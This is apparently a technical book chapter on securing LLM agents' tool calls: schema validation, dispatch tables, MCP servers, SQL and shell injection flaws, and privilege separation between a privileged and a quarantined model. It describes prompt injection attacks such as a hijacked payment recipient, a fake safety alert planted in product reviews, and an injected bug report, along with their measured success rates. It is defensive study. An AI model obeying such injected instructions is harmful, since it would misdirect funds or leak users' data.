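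| Constraint | OpenAI | Anthropic | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number range (`minimum`, `maximum`) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Text pattern (`pattern`) | Yes | Yes, if simple | No |
| Text length (`minLength`, `maxLength`) | Yes | No | No |

If a schema sets a `maximum` of 5,000 for `amount_cents`, OpenAI's strict mode prevents the model from generating 7,500. Anthropic returns an error if a developer sends a strict schema that contains `maximum`. Most of Anthropic's software helpers avoid the error by removing the limit from the schema and adding it to the field's description. The limit is then only text in the prompt, so the model can still exceed it. Some helpers also check the response against the original schema, but developers who don't use one of those have to write the check themselves.

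Even the supported features have exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic both note that a refusal, or a response cut off at the length limit, may not match the schema. Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalisation of fixed choices, so a model could return a value that differs from the declared one by a capital letter, typically after a space. OpenAI does not support number ranges on fine-tuned models, and it turns strict mode off for any calls these models make at the same time.

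Compiling grammars also takes time and memory. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* warns that the first use of a new schema on Bedrock may take up to a few minutes. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters per request, because each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. It advises developers with many tools to reserve strict mode for the ones where a violation would cause real problems. In the shop, `issue_refund` should be the first tool to use strict mode.

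Both companies advertise that developers no longer need to validate and retry badly formed calls. That is mostly true for argument types, but a host that relies on the provider to enforce the 5,000-cent limit will get a strict check from one provider and almost none from another. Switching providers could leave the limit unenforced even if the tool's declaration stays the same.

### Looking up the name and validating the arguments

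The host's own check doesn't depend on the provider. It can be very short:

```
TOOLS = { "get_order": ..., "issue_refund": ...,
          "send_message": ... }

def run(call, customer):
    tool = TOOLS.get(call.name)
    if tool is None:
        raise UnknownTool(call.name)
    validate(call.arguments, tool.schema)
    return tool.code(call.arguments, customer)
```

`TOOLS` is a *dispatch table*, which connects each permitted name to a schema and a piece of code. The shop's program may well contain a function called `delete_order` for its staff. The model can generate that name, perhaps because a delivery note mentions it, but the lookup finds nothing and the call goes no further. OpenAI's sample code does the same with a list of known names and a final branch that raises the error "Unknown function". A host that instead used reflection to find a function by name would make every function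 in the program callable. (The section on deployed agents returns to hosts that accept undeclared names.)

The lookup has to come first because the name determines which schema applies. `validate` then compares each argument with that schema and throws an exception for an amount of 7,500. The last line passes the customer's number from the login session, which the model cannot change, so the refund code can check who owns the order.

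The table can also change between steps. OpenAI lets developers declare all their tools but restrict a given request to some of them. The shop could allow only `get_order` until a customer has confirmed her email address. The host should then look up calls in the same shorter list, so that the restriction still holds if the provider fails to enforce it.

### An experiment with prose, schemas and error details

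Whether schemas improve an agent's calls is a separate question from whether a host can reject the bad ones. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tried to isolate the effect. They gave a model tools for diagnosing faults in software, such as searching logs and editing files, and described the tools in one of three ways:

- Prose documentation.
- JSON Schema.
- JSON Schema, with detailed feedback on which field of a rejected call was wrong.

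Sigdel and Baral generated all three descriptions from the same contract, so each contained the same rules. They also kept the tools, tasks and decoding settings the same, which means the comparison tests the effect of what the model read, not of constrained decoding. The model attempted eight tasks under each description, with budgets of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps and three random seeds per budget. They scored 276 runs and excluded another 12 because the model timed out.

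| Mean number per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with error details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that failed when run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Well-formed calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by about 31%, but well-formed, useless calls more than tripled. Adding the first and last rows gives 6.32 bad calls per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas, so the model wasted about as many steps as before. Some of the shift is mechanical, because a malformed call never runs and so nobody counts it as the wrong choice for the task, and a model that makes more valid calls has more chances to make useless ones. The detailed feedback did not change any of these averages.

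The study is very weak evidence about current agents, though. Its only model was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with a tiny 0.5 billion parameters. It did not complete a single task in any run, so Sigdel and Baral could not compare success rates as planned. Results from a model that never succeeds can't show whether fewer malformed calls lead to more finished work, and the model may be too weak to use an error message that a larger model could use. The seeds probably added little independent evidence because the decoding was deterministic. The distinction between the rows is still useful. In the shop, the first row would contain the 7,500-cent refund, and the last would contain the refund on the kettle.

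### When somebody else declares the tool

So far the shop has written both the declaration and the code behind it, but agents often use other companies' tools too. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to a courier's tools for tracking parcels and claiming for lost ones. In the Model Context Protocol, the courier runs a *server* that offers the tools, and the shop's host contains a *client* that connects to it. The client requests a list of tools, passes their declarations to the model, and sends the model's calls to the server. The courier writes these declarations to describe how its own tools behave.

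The server must validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A tool may also declare an output schema, which works like a return type. Model Context Protocol requires the server to return results that match this schema and recommends that the client check them. If the schema for `track_parcel` limits the status to four values, a client that checks will detect any other value. But a courier's remark about the delivery still has to be a string, which can contain injected instructions. For older clients, the server should also send the same result as plain text.

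**Changing lists.** A server may change its tools at any time. In the July 2026 version, the list must not depend on the connection or on earlier calls. It may depend on the caller's permissions, so the courier could hide its claims tool from customers who aren't allowed to use it. A server that supports notifications should announce changes to clients that have subscribed. Each list also includes an estimate of how long it will stay fresh, which is five minutes in Model Context Protocol's example. A client that reuses a stored list may therefore validate calls against an old schema for a while. A more serious risk is that the server replaces a harmless declaration after a person has approved it. A cautious host can compare each new list with the approved one and treat any changed declaration as a new tool.

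**Name collisions.** Model Context Protocol recommends that tool names be unique within a server, but different servers may use the same name. One server's `send_message` may message a customer, while the courier's texts a driver. If the host stores both in one dispatch table under their bare names, the second overwrites the first, and a message meant for a customer goes to the courier. The protocol suggests adding a prefix for each server, such as `courier.send_message`. The host should choose the prefix, because the names servers report are unverified and may be identical.

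**Annotations.** Servers can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or dealing with the outside world. A client might skip the confirmation prompt for a tool labelled read-only, or retry a call after a timeout if the tool is labelled safe to repeat. If a refund tool is wrongly labelled safe to repeat, a retry could refund the customer twice. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

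The protocol's designers argued about this rule from the start. In a post on the history of annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) quotes Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, who wondered how a client could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting clients decide how much weight to give it. By default, clients should assume that a tool with no annotations may change things, destroy data and reach outside systems, and that it is unsafe to repeat. But many servers provide no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply these defaults.

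The post concludes that annotations "aren't enforcement". If a rule is useful only when an annotation is true, the authorisation system, the network or the program that runs the tool should enforce it. Java's `private` keyword is also a declaration, but the language enforces it. Nothing comparable enforces an annotation on a remote tool, so the server can declare a tool read-only and then delete files.

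**Handles.** The July 2026 version also removed sessions, so a server can no longer use the connection to keep track of what an agent was doing. If the courier's server opens a claim for a lost parcel, it should return an identifier, called a *handle*, which the model repeats in later calls. The protocol's guidance calls a handle "a name, not a capability". On a server that authenticates its callers, knowing a handle, like knowing an order number, doesn't prove that the caller is allowed to use it.

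On a server without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, as with a capability. The guidance therefore recommends making handles long and random, and letting them expire. Such a handle is less protected than a reference in an object-capability language, however, because it is ordinary text in the model's input, and injected instructions could lead the model to copy it into an email.

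### Whether tools do what they declare

A tool can behave differently from its declaration even when a call passes every check. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, looked for such cases in four benchmarks, which are simulated environments for testing agents. They audited 34 tools that change data or are described as changing it. For each tool, they rewrote the promises in its description, schema and messages as a contract of preconditions, effects and invariants that a program can check. For three of the benchmarks, the program recorded the environment's state before and after calling each tool. They checked the fourth, MedAgentBench, by reading its code.

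They confirmed seven defective tools, plus one problem in how a benchmark grades its results. A later audit of further tools added more. Some examples:

| Tool | What the agent reads | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| `refuel_data`, in a telephone company simulation | The line must be active | Adds data to suspended lines too, and bills for it |
| `update_scheduled_transaction`, in a bank | `recurring` sets whether a payment repeats | Can turn repetition on but not off, and reports success either way |
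| `reserve_car_rental`, in a travel agency | The booking has an end time | Leaves the end time out of the booking but repeats it in the success message |
| `cancel_calendar_event`, in an office | The event will no longer appear in the calendar | Marks it as cancelled, but both listing tools still return it |

In the first case, somebody had commented out the check on the line's status, so it never ran. The checker asked for 40 gigabytes on a suspended line, and the tool added them, created a bill for $80 and reported success. In Meyer's terms, the precondition was in the published contract, but the tool did not enforce it.

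MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's patient records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the environment replies that it has accepted and executed the request, but no code makes the change. The MedAgentBench paper discloses this as a deliberate choice, but the agent isn't told. The grader then treats the reply as evidence of the write. None of the 150 tasks that require an action has a grader that reads the changed record back. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept a simplification if the interface describes it, but count it as a defect if the interface promises something else.

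The researchers calculated a mismatch rate only for AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks. At least 5 of its 25 tools that change data did not match their descriptions. The true number may be higher, because the checker missed most of the defects that the researchers planted to test it. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the defect but no test call triggered it. None of the checker's 25 flags on altered tools was a false alarm, but it wrongly flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look like defects.

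People reading the code found seven of the eight original problems, and a simple scan of the source found the other. The automated checker, which runs the tools, mainly confirmed them. On 12 further AgentDojo tools, it found one defect that nobody had suspected, the cancelled calendar event.

These results don't give a failure rate for tools that companies deploy. Benchmark tools are simplified imitations, and the researchers chose two of the four benchmarks because they already knew of defects in them. The defects may also rarely matter in practice. When the researchers replayed ten of the benchmark's reference solutions for tasks exposed to two of the defects, none triggered either defect. They then built 1,120 sequences that suspend a telephone line, add data and reactivate the line. The benchmark's grader passed every sequence with the defective tool and failed every one after the researchers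 repaired the tool.

The closest equivalent in the shop would be an `issue_refund` that ignores `amount_cents` and always refunds the full price. A request for 500 cents on the lamp would pass the schema, the dispatch table and the validator. The tool would then refund 2,400 cents but could return `{"refunded_cents": 500}`, which would match a sound output schema. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to grade changes from stored data instead of success messages. The shop's host can do this by reading the refunded total from the payment records before and after each call and comparing the difference with the amount requested.

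## What free-text arguments let through

A validator can reject a refund of 7,500 cents because `issue_refund` declares a range for the amount. The `body` of `send_message` and the `sql` of `run_query` have only the type `string`, with no range or list of choices, so almost any value passes.

### Four million calls against 10^395

Suppose the shop adds a tool for its own staff, `set_status(order_id, status)`, which accepts an order number from 1 to 1,000,000 and one of four statuses. Its declaration permits

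1,000,000 × 4 = 4,000,000 calls.

A reviewer doesn't need to try every possible call, which would be too many to do by hand. Every call sets the status of one order, so anyone who reads the code once knows roughly the worst the tool can do.

A string of 200 characters, each one of the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, permits

95^200 ≈ 10^395 values.

No amount of testing covers a meaningful share of the values a free-text argument can take. A large number of possible values isn't dangerous in itself, though. A 200-character gift message can take just as many, but if the shop only prints it on a card, the worst outcome is an offensive card. A parameter called `delete_all_orders` can only be true or false, yet it can delete every order. The effects of a string are hard to bound because they depend on what reads it, and a function's signature doesn't specify that.

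Loosely typed parameters are very common. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of web services, the kind of service that developers often turn into agent tools. Only 7.5% of the parameters declared a list of permitted values, and 15.2% declared any constraint that a program could check, such as a list, a pattern or a number range. These figures cover numeric and true-or-false parameters as well as strings. A well-formed schema can still permit nearly any value, and broken schemas don't seem to be the problem. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no fatal schema error in any of 2,766 tools on 195 randomly drawn tool servers.

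### Sorting strings by what reads them

| What reads the string | Example | What a type or format check can reject | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage or a screen | The body of an email | Text that is too long | A false promise, or another customer's address |
| A lookup that selects a target | A recipient, a file path, a web address | A malformed address | A well-formed address of the wrong target |
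| An interpreter | SQL, a shell command, program code | Very little | What the program does |
| Another model, or a person | A request to the warehouse's agent | Text that is too long | What the reader does next |

Text that a program only stores or displays is the mildest case, but it can become dangerous when something new reads it. The delivery note was harmless while only couriers read it, and became a route for prompt injection when the shop connected a model to `get_order`. If the shop later shows gift messages on a web page, a customer's browser may run any code inside them unless the page first escapes it so that it displays as text. Neither change would alter how the field is declared.

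When a free-text argument identifies a target, an attacker can substitute a different one. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the 100 dollars on a bill to the company named in the bill, but a message elsewhere in the agent's input names a different account for the payment. If the agent follows the message, the tool and the amount stay the same, and the new recipient is still a valid string. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking, because a filter that checks only which tool the model picked will not catch it. They built a monitor that also checks where sensitive arguments came from (covered in a later section). When they removed the argument checks in one set of tests, the share of successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

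Format checks don't help much with identifiers. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, describe a tool that downloads a web page and converts it to plain text. Its code checked only that the address wasn't empty, so an attacker could steer the model into requesting private pages on the server's own network. A contributor then limited the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that known ways around this kind of check still worked. A schema that requires a valid web address would not have prevented the attack, because a private page's address is also valid. A valid number can also identify something that should be off limits, as in the earlier call for another customer's order.

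A string argument that an interpreter reads is a program. `run_query` passes its argument to the database under some account, and the database runs any statement that account is allowed to run, so calling the tool is close to logging in to the database. Renaming it `look_up_order`, or adding "for reading only" to its description, would not change what the account can do. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to an agent's tools. With `get_order` and an ownership check, the attacker could at worst see one customer's orders, whereas `run_query` with an account that can write may let them destroy the whole database.

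A tool's declaration often doesn't reveal that a string will end up in an interpreter. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a text editor for agents whose `command` parameter allows five fixed choices and whose `path` parameter is a string. If the path refers to a folder, the code lists the folder's contents by pasting the path into a command for the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The code checks that the path is absolute, meaning that it starts from the root of the file system, but an absolute path can still contain characters with a special meaning to the shell. A reviewer who read only the declaration would take `path` for an identifier and miss that it becomes part of a shell command.

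The last kind of string is an instruction to another model or to a person. Suppose the shop adds `ask_warehouse(request: string)`, which passes a request to an agent at the warehouse. The refunds assistant has no permission to ship anything, but the warehouse's agent does, so a persuasive request can get it to send a customer a free lamp. A message to a member of staff that reads "identity checked, please refund 500 dollars" works the same way. The host can't block these requests by parsing them, because English has no grammar that separates permitted requests from forbidden ones, but it can limit what the second agent may do. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, if a request came from a customer's chat, the warehouse's agent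 could do only what it would do if the customer asked directly.

### How parameterised queries separate code from data

Web developers met a version of this problem in the 1990s. A typical program built its database query by joining strings:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + text
```

If a visitor enters `1042`, the database returns one order. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor enters `1042 OR 1=1` instead, and the database returns all the orders in the table because the condition is true for every row.

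Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), worked out a precise definition. Before a database runs a query, it parses the text into a tree, which shows how the parts belong together:

```
  id = 1042              id = 1042 OR 1 = 1

      =                          OR
     / \                       /    \
   id   1042                  =      =
                             / \    / \
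                           id 1042 1   1
```

On the left, the visitor's text fills one position in the tree, the number. On the right, no single branch contains the visitor's text and nothing else, because `1042` belongs to the first comparison and the rest hangs from the `OR`. The definition uses a set U of permitted forms, such as numbers and quoted text. A query is an attack if it parses correctly but contains an input that is not one complete branch of a form in U. Su and Wassermann built a checker that marks the start and end of each input, parses the finished query, and blocks it if any input fails this test. It made no mistakes on their test data and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

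The definition also explains why filtering out suspicious characters was a poor defence. Many programs removed or doubled quotation marks, but the attack above contains none, because numbers in SQL don't need them. Banning the single quotation mark also rejects valid names such as O'Brian.

The standard remedy is the parameterised query, here with a question mark as the placeholder for the value:

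```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?
```

A parameterised query sends the statement and the value to the database separately, so the programmer's text fixes the whole parse tree except for the position where the value goes. The database would treat `1042 OR 1=1` as a single order number. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security foundation, lists parameterised queries as the first defence and strongly discourages escaping, which neutralises special characters one by one.

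This works because the database treats the statement and the values differently, and because the programmer knows beforehand which part is which. Neither holds for a prompt, where the model computes each token from a single sequence containing both the shop's instructions and the delivery note. The model has no earlier step that fixes the instructions before the note arrives, so a prompt has no equivalent of a placeholder.

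A host can therefore separate code from data where the model's output enters the database, but not where the delivery note enters the model. With `get_order`, an injected note can only change which integer goes into the placeholder. `run_query` has no placeholder, and Su and Wassermann's checker doesn't help, because it accepts every query if U includes whole statements and rejects every query if U includes only values.

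David C notes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. Developers of agent tools have since repeated many of the older mistakes.

### Injection flaws in tool servers

Several groups have counted security flaws in Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and related software. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE database, the main public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for reports up to February 2026. Of the 119 records that matched, 24 were confirmed flaws in the protocol's software; the letters MCP also stand for several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues combined catalogue entries with reports from the pages of 100 popular projects and found 53 flaws in 45 servers. Hou and colleagues wrote an analyser that follows data through a server's code to see whether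 it reaches a dangerous operation, ran it on 15,452 public code repositories, and confirmed the results by hand.

| Kind of flaw | He and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running commands or code | 11 | 29 | 111 |
| Reaching files outside the permitted folder | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Database queries | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Web requests to forbidden addresses | 0 | 3 | 2 |
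| Other, such as missing access control | 8 | 10 | not studied |
| Total | 24 | 53 | 118 |

The first two columns can't be added because both groups drew on the same catalogue for the same period. The groups agree on the main cause. Of their 24 cases, He and colleagues traced 18 to insufficient input validation, and Shi and colleagues found that attackers trigger 40 of the 53 when the model calls a tool rather than when the host first loads the tool's declaration.

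None of these counts can be taken as a rate for servers in general. Hou and colleagues confirmed flaws in only 87 servers, about 0.6% of the repositories, but they reviewed only the riskiest results and applied strict standards before reporting anything. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (October 2025) flagged many more servers as vulnerable, 377 in a single public registry, and a hand check of 41 of them confirmed 37. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers on the open internet and led to 68 registered security advisories, though these may not all involve injection.

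Shell commands are a much bigger problem than SQL. In Hou and colleagues' results, 97 of the 118 paths ended in one of three closely related JavaScript functions that run a line of text as a command. Tool servers often wrap existing command-line programs, as He and colleagues point out, which probably explains the pattern. The rough equivalent of a parameterised query is for the server to start a program directly and pass it a list of separate arguments, so that no shell interprets them. The program may still misread an argument as one of its own options, so the server has to check for that too.

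Experienced developers make these mistakes too. Three of He and colleagues' 24 cases, all rated critical, were in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. In one, the server passed arguments to Git without checking them, and in another it failed to keep a path inside the permitted repository. Anthropic fixed both in December 2025. *MCPGuard* (2025) suggests that some developers leave out validation to gain flexibility or speed.

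Stricter argument types would not have prevented every case. One server that Hou and colleagues examined takes the short name of a security report, downloads the report from a website, and runs part of the response as code. The dangerous text comes from the website, so a stricter type for the name would not have blocked it.

Shi and colleagues found that the average fix took 37 days and changed about 200 lines of code in three files, and that 4 of 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. They therefore tried a simpler remedy, adding warnings to the tool's description and asking the model to reconsider each call. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, attacks succeeded in 57% of attempts without a defence, 7% with warnings about the tool's actual weakness, and 0.04% when the model also reconsidered its calls. Even warnings about the wrong weakness cut the rate to 10%, so much of the effect may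 come from making the model more cautious in general. Both measures count successful attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls the model refused. The approach may be useful while a fix is pending, but the flaw stays in the server, and as He and colleagues note, attackers can exploit such flaws directly, without a model.

### Narrower parameters and their costs

The simplest way to restrict a string is to replace it with a list of choices. In the *SilentProbe* study, Li and colleagues asked twelve models to search a commercial database of people by department. The database accepted 18 department names, but the declaration typed the parameter as a string and gave only one name, "executive", as an example. For any word not among the 18, such as "engineering", the service returned no results and no error. The models failed in all 88 attempts. When the researchers listed the accepted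 names in the schema, the models failed in none of 89 attempts. In 3 of 395 calls across the study, a model still generated a value outside the declared list, so the host has to validate even these parameters.

Several of the researchers work for the company whose service they used to reach the databases. The experiment tested honest mistakes, not attacks, but a list helps with security for the same reason it helped here, since a value from a list of 18 names can't contain a shell command.

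Somebody has to keep a list of permitted values complete. Another service in the study described a car's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified cars, the models chose `used` all 23 times and got back plausible results for the wrong cars. As with the refund reasons under constrained decoding, the closest listed value was wrong but looked fine.

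When the valid targets differ from one customer to the next, the host can issue its own identifiers instead of using a fixed list, as it does when it numbers the customer's orders 1 and 2. `send_message` already works partly this way, since it takes a customer number and the host looks up the email address. The model can't send the shop's data to an address found in a delivery note, because the tool has no field for an email address. However, the host must know every legitimate target in advance. A personal assistant that has to email a plumber its user found this morning needs a way to add the address, and probably a person to approve it.

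Splitting a general tool into narrow ones restricts what an agent can do as well as what it can act on. The text editor with five commands could become five tools, and an agent that only needs to read files would get only the viewing tool. But every extra tool takes time to write and review, takes up space in the model's input, and gives the model another chance to pick the wrong one.

A *refinement type* keeps the original type but adds a condition, such as "an integer n with 1 ≤ n ≤ 5000" or "a string that matches this pattern". If the courier's tracking codes have two capital letters and nine digits, a pattern cuts the possible values to

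26² × 10⁹ ≈ 6.8 × 10¹¹.

That is still a huge number, but none of the values contains a space or a quotation mark, so none can be a sentence or a shell command. Patterns are much weaker for names, paths and web addresses, because legitimate values vary so much. Patterns can also introduce problems. One of He and colleagues' 24 cases was a badly designed pattern that takes extremely long to check against certain inputs, which lets an attacker freeze the server.

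To guard against unsafe paths and web addresses, code usually has to do more than match a pattern. Hou and colleagues' analyser accepts a path guard as effective when the code first works out which file the path refers to and then checks that this file is inside the permitted folder. The order matters because a path can appear to stay inside a folder but lead out of it. For a web address, the analyser accepts code that fixes the site and lets the argument fill in only the rest.

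### Reworking `run_query`

Suppose the shop gave its assistant `run_query` because customers ask questions that `get_order` can't answer, such as what they bought in March. The programmers could replace it with a narrower tool:

```
search_orders(status: any | ordered | shipped | delivered | returned,
              placed_after: date,
              sort_by: date | price,
              limit: integer from 1 to 20)
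```

The host then builds the query from a fixed statement:

```
SELECT id, placed_on, price_cents, status
FROM   orders
WHERE  customer_id = ?  AND  placed_on > ?  AND  status = ?
ORDER BY placed_on
LIMIT  ?
```

The customer's number comes from the login session, so the model can't search anyone else's orders. JSON has no date type, so `placed_after` arrives as a string. The host converts it to a date and rejects the call if the conversion fails. When the status is `any`, the code doesn't filter by status.

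Sorting needs separate treatment because a placeholder can hold only a value, not a column name. OWASP recommends that the code choose such names itself. Here the code would translate `date` into `placed_on` and `price` into `price_cents`, and never copy the model's text into the statement.

With ten years of dates, the new tool permits about

5 × 3,650 × 2 × 20 = 730,000 calls,

and every one of them reads up to 20 of the customer's own orders. The price is flexibility. A customer who asks which order contained a green lampshade will get no help from this tool until somebody adds a parameter for products.

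The shop's managers need more freedom than that, since they may want any combination of conditions. For them, the programmers could let the model build a small syntax tree in JSON:

```
{"and": [ {"field": "status",      "op": "=", "value": "returned"},
          {"field": "price_cents", "op": ">", "value": 2000} ]}
```

The host goes through the tree one node at a time. It checks each field against a list of permitted columns, each operator against a list of comparisons, and each value against the column's type, and then writes `status = ? AND price_cents > ?` with the values bound to the placeholders. Su and Wassermann's set U similarly lets a programmer choose which forms an input may take. They note that some programs need to accept more than simple values. Bugzilla, a bug tracker, lets users store whole conditions and reuse them later.

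The host could also accept ordinary SQL, parse it, and reject any statement outside a permitted subset. Models are trained on a great deal of SQL, so this may be easier for them than a format the shop invented. But it is riskier, because the host's parser has to interpret every statement the same way the database's parser does. Otherwise, the host may approve one query while the database runs another. Allowing only statements that start with `SELECT` is not enough either, because such a statement can call a database function that changes data.

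The database account's permissions limit what the tool can do even if all of this code has mistakes. OWASP advises developers to start with no rights and add only those an application needs. For a tool that only reads, that means an account without write permission. The administrator can restrict access further with a *view*, a virtual table that shows only selected rows and columns. The administrator can also allow the account to run only certain stored procedures, which are queries saved in the database.

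| Version | What the model controls | Worst single call |
|---|---|---|
| `run_query`, account that can write | The whole statement | Deletes every order |
| `run_query`, read-only account | The whole statement | Returns every customer's records |
| `run_query`, read-only view without names or addresses | The whole statement | Returns every order, without the customers' details |
| Syntax tree in JSON | Conditions on permitted columns | Returns every order that the host's own conditions allow |
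| `search_orders` | Four restricted values | Returns the wrong 20 of the customer's own orders |

The first three versions have the same signature and differ only in the database account. Any of the three could also tie up the database with a very slow query. Restricting the account to one customer's rows is harder than hiding columns, because the shop usually has a single account for all its customers. The host would have to pass the customer's identity to the database in a way that the model's SQL can't change. Separate accounts and views also need maintenance whenever the tables change.

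The `body` of `send_message` is harder to replace, because customers expect an answer to what they wrote. The shop could offer a few templates, such as `refund_paid` and `photo_needed`, and have the host fill in the amount from the payment records. The agent could then no longer promise 500 dollars that nobody approved, but a customer with an unusual question would get a stock reply or wait for a member of staff. As a reasonable compromise, the shop could require templates for any message that commits it to paying money and allow free text for the rest.

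## Passing untrusted data to the model only as numbers, booleans and fixed choices

The narrower tools above restrict the text a model sends out, but the text of an incoming delivery note can still influence the model's next call. The host can prevent this by hiding the note from the model that chooses the calls. That model then needs another way to learn what matters in the note, such as whether the customer wants the courier to phone first.

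### Variables that the acting model cannot read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and chooses tool calls. The *quarantined* model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any time. The host keeps the untrusted text in variables and tells the privileged model only their names. If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the steps are:

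1. The privileged model calls the email tool, and the host stores the email as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The host puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the output as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model generates a reply containing the name `$VAR2`. The host replaces the name with the summary and shows the reply to the user.

The variables are *opaque*, meaning the privileged model can pass them on but can't read them. An instruction hidden in the email may spoil the summary, but it can't trigger a tool call, because the privileged model, which has the tools, never receives it.

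Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. It also rules out every task in which the right action depends on what the text says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contains, and data-dependent otherwise. Forwarding the last three emails to a colleague is data-independent. Adding a meeting to the calendar if one of those emails contains a request for one is data-dependent, because the correct calls differ from one mailbox to another.

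Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, this way. They found that 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks were data-dependent, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in workplace messaging. So the original pattern may suit an office assistant fairly well but be useless for many payments.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of several fixed categories, the host can check that the output is one of those categories and then pass it to the privileged model.

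### Four types that may cross

*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general design called *type-directed privilege separation*. The privileged model may receive four types of data from the quarantined model: integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), booleans (true or false), and choices from a list written in advance by the developer. A single answer can combine several of these. Free text can still be passed in opaque variables.

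In the refunds assistant, the host could replace the delivery note with a small record:

```
read_note(order_id) -> {
    request: call_first | leave_with_neighbour | none | other,
    floor:   integer from 0 to 60
}
```

A note claiming that staff have approved the maximum refund would then reach the privileged model as `other`, or at worst as a wrong choice from the list. The host has to check the record with ordinary code, because an injected note could make the quarantined model output a sentence instead of one of the fixed choices. The host should also leave the rejected sentence out of any error message, or the privileged model could read it there.

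### Turning reviews into scores

Jacob and colleagues tested the design on three agents. One shops in WebShop, a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products. A user asks for an item with certain features, and the agent searches, opens product pages and buys something. Customer reviews help it judge quality, but anyone can write one. In the attack, a malicious reviewer tries to hurt a competitor by ending a review of its product with a fake safety alert, which tells the agent that the item is illegal and that it must leave the page.

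In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review separately and returns two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score, along with the number of reviews so that it can tell when there is little evidence.

Taking the median limits how much a single compromised review can change the result. Suppose each review gets a support score from 0 to 10, and five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. If an injected instruction turns one of the nines into a zero, the mean falls from 8.2 to 6.4 but the median stays at 8. An attacker who controls three of the five reviews can set the median to any score. Jacob and colleagues assume that most reviews are honest, which is reasonable for a popular product but less so for a new one with three reviews.

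### Meeting times and bug locations

The second agent arranges meetings by email and can read its user's calendar. The attacker, who is the other party to the meeting, asks for the whole calendar, including private event descriptions. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads the emails and returns a list of proposed time slots, each chosen from a fixed set. The privileged model compares the slots with the calendar. Another model writes the reply and receives only the new times to propose. The topic of the meeting stays in an opaque variable until the host copies it into the calendar entry.

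The third agent fixes bugs in software. The attacker adds a line to a bug report, asking the agent to create an unrelated file. The quarantined model reads the report and locates the bug. In this case it has some tools, because it has to search the code, but it works on a separate read-only copy. It identifies the file by its position in a sorted list, so that no file name has to be passed to the privileged model, and gives the relevant line numbers. Jacob and colleagues also list 52 permitted categories of bug, such as "race condition", and eight roles that a region of code can play. The privileged model writes the fix without seeing the report.

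| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks successful, undefended | Attacks successful, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence causes no measurable drop in the shopping and calendar agents' success rates. With it, the shopping agent succeeds on three more of 500 requests, and the calendar agent on one more of 100 email threads. The bug-fixing agent succeeds about a third less often, probably because bug reports often explain what the program should have done, which line numbers and a category can't convey.

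### Counting the bits

A value with n possibilities carries at most log₂(n) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Even an attacker who fully controls the quarantined model can send no more than that with each such value.

| What crosses | Possible values | Bits, at most |
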